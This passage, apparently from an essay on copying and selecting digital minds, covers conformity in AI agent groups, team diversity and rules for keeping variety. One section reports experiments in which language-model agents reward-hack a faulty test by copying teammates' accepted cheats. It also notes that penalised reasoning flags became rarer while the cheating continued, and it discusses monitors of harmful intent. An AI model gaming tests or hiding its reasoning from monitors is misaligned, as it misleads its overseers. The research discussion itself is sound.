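Here μ_A is the chance of writing A when only B is in view, and μ_B is the chance of writing B when only A is in view. An agent that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5 percent of the time. The sum of μ_A and μ_B averaged 9 percent for terms that agents had coined on the wiki and 28 percent for ordinary typing habits, such as putting a word in capitals. This remaining independence keeps the rarer form from vanishing, as new curious minds do in the flag model.

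Agents mostly copied the wiki page they were writing on, so each page was fairly consistent but differed from other pages. Two uses of the same convention were 19 percentage points more likely to match if they were on the same page than on different pages. Copied minds that worked in separate groups might likewise develop different customs, and lose those differences if every group read the same messages.

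The records don't show which pages each agent read, so De Marzo and colleagues had to infer that agents copied each other from what was on display when each one wrote. The inference is reasonable, because if the agents wrote alike only because they were the same model, their shared way of writing would not vary with the page. The conventions also outlasted the agents that started them. An employer who stopped copying a flagged mind would not remove any ideas that mind had already left where others would read them.

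### Groups that follow the majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested whether AI agents would adopt the majority's opinion. In a typical simulation, 50 copies of one language model each started with one of two opposing opinions. A program repeatedly picked a copy at random, showed it the others' opinions and prompted it to say which opinion it supported. The copies had no memory of earlier turns. The researchers tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

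Let m be the share of copies that support opinion A minus the share that support B. For almost all models and opinions, the chance that a copy chose A followed the formula:

P(A) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly the copies follow the majority, and h measures how far they lean towards A on their own.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, a copy chooses A 60 percent of the time, so the group will usually come to agree on A. But if 90 percent of the group starts out supporting B, a copy chooses A only 6 percent of the time, and the group stays with B even though every member leans toward A. If the leaning is strong enough that a copy in an evenly divided group would choose A more than about 74 percent of the time, a large group with the same β ends up with A from any starting point.

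In the experiments, the initial split of opinion affected where a group ended up on some questions but not others. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, however few supported it at first. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, evenly divided groups settled on self-identification, but when 90 percent of the copies started out favouring biological sex, almost every group stayed with it. For about 60 percent of the opinion pairs, an initial majority could keep Gemma's copies on an opinion that an evenly divided group would have rejected. The figure was similar for Gemini and about 30 percent for ChatGPT.

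Temporary influence could permanently change a group's opinion. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 Gemma copies, and the group switched sides on the gender question. It did not switch back after the stubborn agents were removed. On the energy question, the group returned to its original opinion even after the researchers had added 225 stubborn agents. An overseer who briefly imposed a doctrine could therefore leave behind a population that kept to it without further flags, but only on questions where the minds had no strong leaning.

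In the study's title, "misalignment" means only that a group has settled on a view that goes against its members' leaning, not that it has done anything dangerous. The copies saw no arguments or evidence, and a mind that remembered why it held an opinion might be less likely to change it. Still, the study is a fairly direct test of what copies do when they know only the majority's view.

Agents may also copy one another when it doesn't help them. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compared several kinds of agents with people in a game where players guessed the location of the highest payoff. The language-model agents copied others more than the people or any other agents did, and their guesses quickly bunched together. The correlation between how often a language-model agent copied and its payoff was weak (0.25), compared with 0.87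 to 0.90 for two types of agent that followed mathematical search rules. The language-model agents seem to have paid much less attention to payoffs when copying than the 512 simulated users in the study by Willis and colleagues, who compared payoffs before switching to someone else's assistant.

### How cheating spreads

Following others can mean breaking the rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, so an honest agent could only submit failing code or report the fault. To pass, an agent had to break its instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents from six leading models.

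Working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated in the first experiment. Among agents in teams that saw a teammate's cheat which the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat was often enough, as a later experiment with three OpenAI models found:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
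| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Differences in training may explain this, so language models don't inevitably copy a teammate's cheat.

The cheat labelled as accepted seems to have worked partly as permission. In one version, agents saw no cheat and were only told that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. This raised cheating among single agents from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. Vaid also examined an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a program trained to recognise the internal activity that occurs when the model has been told cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label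 scored 0.35.

But agents also learned the method. When a note in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 workers cheated after seeing one. Vaid also cites research in which penalising flagged reasoning made flags rarer but did not change the conduct.

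If a firm that copies its workers used a faulty test that accepted cheating, other agents would take the acceptance as permission to cheat. If the firm also made its next copies from the agents whose work had passed, it would copy the cheats and leave out the honest agents, producing a population that was uniform but not obedient. Whether the habit survived copying would depend on what the copies received. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. A saved state with all its memories is more like the continuing conversation, so it would probably pass on more of the habit than notes would.

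Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. The researchers planted one cheat in each network, and none of the submissions carried an "accepted" label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every experiment used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the researchers planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary work.

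Honest agents could slow the spread by speaking up. In one experiment, a single cheater with no opposition led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. A warning worked much less well once the system had approved the cheat. Even with the warning, 82 percent of agents then cheated, compared with 20 percent when the same cheat had no approval label.

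## What variety is worth and which copying rules would keep it

In one of Vaid's experiments, a single warning stopped most agents from copying a cheat. A firm that no longer copied agents inclined to object would have had nobody to give that warning. But many unusual opinions are false, a few unusual minds may be dangerous, and protecting variety means giving something up.

### Mill on suppressed opinions

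The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for tolerating dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). A suppressed opinion may be true, and anyone who rules this out assumes they are infallible. If it is mostly false, it may still contain truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even if the prevailing opinion is entirely true, people who never have to defend it come to hold it as a prejudice and forget what it means.

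Copied minds might avoid some of this forgetting, because they inherit their predecessor's beliefs together with the memory of the reasons for them, but they would also inherit its mistakes and hold them with the same confidence.

Mill was writing about people silenced by governments or neighbours, but selection needn't silence anyone. An employer could keep a vanished lineage's arguments in a library, but Mill thought people should hear arguments from someone who believes them. He valued disagreement as a means, useful only until people became much better at recognising all sides of the truth. An overseer might say that digital minds have reached that point, but it flags the minds most likely to dispute this.

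### Varied teams and able teams

An employer can't work out from Mill's argument how much ability to give up for variety. Hong and Page (2004) addressed this trade-off with a simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

In the simulation, 2,000 possible solutions lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver has a list of three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It looks that many places ahead, moves if it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to one. In a team, each member starts where the previous one stopped.

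When steps could be up to 12 places long, a team of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.6, while a team of ten random solvers reached 94.5. With steps of up to 20 places, the averages were 93.5 and 96.1. The best solvers tended to use the same steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that every worse solution can be improved by some solver, and that one solver is better than all the rest. If the pool is large enough, a random team will then outperform a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals are all copies of the same solver.

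In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Thompson uses a counterexample to show that the theorem as stated fails if two solutions can have equal value. She considers the corrected version trivial. If there are six kinds of solver, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty of 10,000 draws will almost certainly all be copies of the best one. The assumptions guarantee that the mixed team wins. Thompson adds that the result has no bearing on hiring, because employers can't clone job applicants.

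An employer of digital minds can clone them, so the insurance firm really could choose between fifty copies of its best claims-checker and a mixed team. But the theorem also assumes that fifty copies achieve no more than one. The copies could divide the claims among themselves, although they would probably still miss the same kinds of mistakes.

Thompson also argued that the random teams in the simulation succeeded because of randomness, not diversity. Teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than typical random teams. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, replied that this measure doesn't capture the range of methods a team can use. They built teams to cover as many step lengths as possible, and these teams outperformed random ones.

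Grim and colleagues also found that the result depends on the problem. In the original simulation, a solver that does well on one problem has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. They made nearby solutions similar in value, so that skill carried over between problems as real expertise does. Teams of the best solvers then did slightly better than random teams when steps could be up to 12 places long. Random teams did better again when there were many more step lengths to choose from.

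*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) offers an opposing theorem in which ability beats diversity. According to *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, diversity may sometimes beat ability, but Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

The simulated teams can also identify a better solution immediately, which a real employer may not be able to do. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that mixed teams of language models do better than uniform ones only if whoever picks from their answers does so well enough. Suppose each member of a uniform team gives an answer worth 60, while a mixed team of five gives one worth 100 and four worth 40. The mixed team does better on average only if the employer picks its best answer more than a third of the time, and picking at random would find that answer only a fifth of the time.

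Variety may help even without debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared 230 mixed teams of small language models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Pooling votes from several different models worked substantially better than using the best single model. Debate took more computation and was slightly less accurate than taking the same number of independent answers.

### Settling too early

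The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how long a community should keep disagreeing. In his simulations, scientists choose between two treatments, use whichever they think is better, and share the results. If everyone sees every result, a run of unlucky results can lead the whole community to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections take longer to agree but more often choose correctly. Stubborn scientists can have the same effect, although a community that is both poorly connected and very stubborn may not agree at all.

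Zollman calls the useful condition "transient diversity" because the community eventually needs to agree. In later simulations by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, fewer connections helped mainly when the two treatments were hard to tell apart. In the flag model's main example, a new curious line lasts about 25 generations on average, which might be long enough to settle an easy question but not a hard one.

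*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) examines whether AI advice makes scientists agree too soon. It simulates 100 research teams that each make 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a particular method. In the main results, the value of each decision depends on nine others. In each round, a team copies a more successful neighbour, tries changing one of its own decisions, or asks an AI for advice. The AI can advise on ten of the decisions and recommends whatever the most successful team is currently doing.

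The researchers measure diversity as the average number of decisions on which two teams differ, added up over the run. The same measure could work for digital minds. If a population split evenly on each of 20 questions, two minds chosen at random would disagree on an average of 10. If 95 percent gave the same answer to each question, they would disagree on about 2.

AI advice reduced diversity by 25 percent on average, but moderate use still improved results when the ten decisions the AI advised on had little to do with the other ten. When the two sets of decisions were closely connected, a choice that suited the leading team often didn't suit the others, and heavy use made results worse. For teams that could explore more decisions on their own, early gains from AI often turned into losses by the end.

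A different kind of AI, which found the single change that would most help each team, improved results under a wider range of conditions. At low rates of use, it preserved diversity or slightly increased it. An employer could do the equivalent by training each mind in its own way instead of replacing it with a copy of the best one. But Fazelpour and colleagues assume this AI can predict exactly how much each change would help, which real advisers seldom can.

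### The case for uniform minds

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of tentative claims, describes several advantages of uniformity. Copies of one mind can share a goal and work towards it without bargaining, and their past behaviour provides a lot of data for predicting what they will do next. If wars and revolutions kept their historical frequency but happened on the timescale of fast digital minds, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. People might then reasonably prefer a society of predictable minds to a more inventive one.

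Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that one way to protect humans would be to create a large majority of digital minds that want to protect them. Those minds would have to agree on protecting humans, though they could differ on other matters.

Uniformity is most valuable when a single mind could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each newly designed mind has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to cause one. In a population of a million separately designed minds, the chance that at least one wants to is 63 percent. If all of them are copies of one mind, and copying doesn't change what they want, the chance is one in a million. The average number of dangerous minds is one in both cases, but in the uniform population either all the minds are dangerous or none are.

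Uniformity is therefore much safer if one dangerous mind is enough to cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe takes thousands of dangerous minds working together, the varied population is safer, because it will almost never contain that many. A compromise would be 100 lineages of 10,000 copies each, which has about a one-in-10,000 chance of containing any dangerous minds.

Copies also share weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind until finding a way to manipulate it, then use that method on the whole lineage. Even if an employer tests one mind thoroughly, every copy will share any weakness the tests missed.

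### Curiosity and harmful intent

The argument for uniformity applies only to what minds intend to do. A population could agree almost completely that mass murder is wrong while disagreeing about religion, physics and the insurance firm's grounds for refusing claims. Oversight could produce such a population only if the monitor can distinguish harmful intent from curiosity.

A monitor can't tell dangerous thoughts from harmless ones by subject alone, because a mind trying to prevent sabotage has to think about how to commit it. Mill thought newspapers should be free to say that corn dealers starve the poor, but that a speaker could deserve punishment for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A monitor would likewise have to consider what a thought was leading to, such as obtaining a weapon or hiding a plan.

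Some private thoughts might also be harmful in themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a powerful mind could create conscious beings within its own thoughts and abuse them. They conclude that the law may need to restrict some things that happen entirely inside a mind.

Even an accurate monitor would mostly flag harmless minds if dangerous ones were rare. Suppose that, in a population of a million minds, half are plain, half are curious, and 100 intend harm. In each generation, the monitor catches 99 of those 100. It wrongly flags one in 100 curious minds and one in 1,000 plain ones, or about 5,500 harmless minds in all. If the employer copied none of the flagged minds, curious minds would fall from half the population to 1 percent in about 510 generations.

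A second examination would slow this fall, as human review does in the flag model. But the examiners would have to study about 5,600 minds each generation and would need better evidence than the monitor used. Neither step would catch minds that plan harm in terms nobody recognises.

### Rules for copying

The simplest rule would let only confirmed, serious findings affect copying, and the employer would never see the other flags. An inspector like Hanson's police spurs, which report only violations of the law, could make this possible. Bostrom and Shulman add that the inspector's source code could be public, so everyone could check how it works.

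A cap on each lineage's share would limit uniformity directly. If no lineage could exceed 1 percent of the population, there would be at least 100 lineages, and a successful attack on one would affect at most 1 percent of minds. But all of them could still be conformist. An employer could also evade the cap by making small changes to a favourite mind and registering the result as a new lineage.

With a lottery, the employer would set a pass mark and choose at random from the minds that met it. In the earlier example of a firm training 100 minds, the best mind produces about 113, against an average of 100. A random choice from the top ten would produce about 109. A lottery wouldn't protect curious minds if a single flag disqualified them, and chance would still eliminate some lineages.

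Fazelpour and colleagues tested something similar with an AI that recommended the choices of a random team from the top tenth. These recommendations worked slightly better than tailored advice when the two halves of the problem were completely independent. They didn't help when the halves were closely connected, and they reduced diversity in every setting.

Saved states would preserve minds that selection had removed. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, mainly for the systems' own sake. They suggest that spending about 0.1 percent of a system's running budget on this might be reasonable. They also propose letting earlier saved states of a mind veto later changes to it. A curious mind from the first generation could then object if its descendants had become timid.

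An archived mind contributes nothing until someone restarts it, and by then its knowledge may be out of date. Someone could also steal its files, which could amount to kidnapping.

### Reserved places

An employer could instead reserve some copying places for curious minds. If it reserves a fraction r of places and the two types compete for the rest, the curious minds' share settles at r/s, where s is the fraction by which flags reduce their copying. In the flag model's main example, s is 0.039, so reserving 2 percent of places keeps about 51 percent of the population curious.

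A reserve this small works because flags remove curious minds slowly. In an evenly split population, flags reduce the curious minds' share by about one percentage point per generation. Curious minds would have filled half of the reserved places anyway, so a 2 percent reserve adds one point back.

The right size for the reserve depends on the penalty. If flag rates were ten times higher, a 2 percent reserve would keep only about 6 percent of the population curious. In the main example, a reserve of more than 3.9 percent would eventually make everyone curious. A minimum share would be easier to control. To keep curious minds at 10 percent or more, the employer would need to give them only about one extra place in 280 each generation. If none were left, the archive could supply them.

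Someone would have to decide which minds are curious, and incurious minds might learn to seem curious. The reserve could then fill with minds that ask showy questions but never reach unwelcome conclusions.

### Methods from evolutionary computing

Programmers who evolve solutions to engineering problems also lose variety when they copy only the best candidates. One remedy is fitness sharing, which David Goldberg and Jon Richardson introduced in 1987. The program divides each candidate's score by the number of similar candidates, usually counting close matches more heavily than distant ones:

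shared score = own score / (sum of similarity to every candidate, including itself)

Similarity is 1 for identical candidates and falls to 0 beyond a chosen distance. Candidates of a common type therefore split their reward among many, while those of a rare type keep most of theirs.

Suppose minds of the same type count as identical and the two types have nothing in common. If each type's score is its chance of avoiding flags, plain minds as a group get 0.990 and curious minds 0.951, however many there are of each. Curious minds then settle at about 49 percent of the population. With flag rates ten times higher, their share is still about 40 percent. But the result depends on how the programmer measures similarity, and minds could gain an advantage by differing in trivial ways.

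Quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall. In a version by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, the program divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best candidate in each square. It makes a slightly changed copy of a stored candidate and tests it to find which square it belongs in. The program keeps the new candidate if that square is empty or if the new candidate scores higher than the one already there.

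Antoine Cully and colleagues used this method to store about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged the robot, it tried a few of the stored walks and, in under two minutes, found one that worked. Most of the 13,000 were worse than the best walk for an undamaged robot, so an ordinary search would have discarded them.

An employer could similarly sort minds by field and by how often they question instructions, then copy the best from each group. Curious minds would then compete only with each other. But if flags still counted against a mind, selection would favour the most cautious members of each group.

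### Permits, bonds and votes

Shulman and Bostrom compare digital reproduction to a machine that could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They expect societies would limit the use of such a machine, because some people would have far more children than they could support. A government might issue permits by quota or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. It might also make a mind share its vote with its copies, to stop people from winning elections by copying themselves.

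These proposals are meant to protect welfare systems and democracy, and their effects on variety would depend on the details. Giving every mind equal copying permits would keep flags from affecting which minds are copied, unless employers could buy permits and transfer them to docile minds. Bonds would favour minds with rich backers, who might prefer the pliable borrowers that Hanson describes. Making copies share votes would remove one reason to mass-produce loyal minds.

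Bostrom and Shulman also think consent wouldn't be enough to protect digital minds. If employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could agree to be copied until its copies formed an "enormous exploited underclass". The population would have become more docile even though each copy had consented. They support freedom of reproduction, speech and thought for digital minds, but think these rights would need adapting for minds with superhuman abilities.

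### Enforcement and competition

An employer could adopt most of these rules voluntarily, but could also drop them whenever they became inconvenient, so each rule would need an outside enforcer. Rivals that ignored a rule might also gain an advantage over employers that followed it.

| Rule | Main cost | Who would enforce it | How competition could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only serious findings affect copying | Careful reviews, and some dangerous minds copied | Inspectors independent of the employer | Rivals save money by acting on every flag |
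| Cap on each lineage | Less work from the best lineage | A registry that can recognise altered copies | Rivals make unlimited copies of their best mind |
| Lottery | Less able minds on average | An auditor of the draw and the pass mark | Rivals always choose the best |
| Archive | Storage and security | A custodian who can refuse the employer's orders to delete | A conqueror destroys the archive |
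| Reserved places | More flags to review, and perhaps lower output | Examiners who can recognise curiosity | Rivals fill every place by output alone |
| Fitness sharing or quality-diversity search | Some copying of weaker minds | Whoever measures how minds differ | Rivals lure away the best lineages with more copies |
| Permits or bonds | Slower population growth | A government that can inspect computers | Employers move to countries without limits |

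How much a reserve helps rivals depends on how much the protected minds produce. Suppose curious minds produce 3 percent less than plain ones, and employers otherwise copy minds in proportion to output. A 2 percent reserve would then keep about 29 percent of the population curious, and total output would be about 0.9 percent lower than in a population of plain minds. If the growth rate fell by the same proportion, a rival with no reserve would be about 16 percent larger after two years of the monthly doubling that Hanson expects. If curious minds produced 3 percent more, the society with the reserve would pull ahead.

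Bostrom and Shulman warn ethically concerned countries and companies against adopting rules so burdensome that they can no longer compete, and prefer joint action. Rivals could create AI systems to enforce a treaty if each side could check that the other hadn't hidden anything in them. The enforcers might be uniform, like the monitors Shulman imagines, but their job would be to protect variety among everyone else. Competition alone might not protect that variety. Hanson expects it to eliminate cultures as well as create them.

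Keeping an archive would be the easiest rule for one society to adopt alone, because it would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of running its minds and so would hardly slow growth. A society that had stopped copying its dissenters under competitive pressure could restart them later, if the people or minds then in charge wanted them back.
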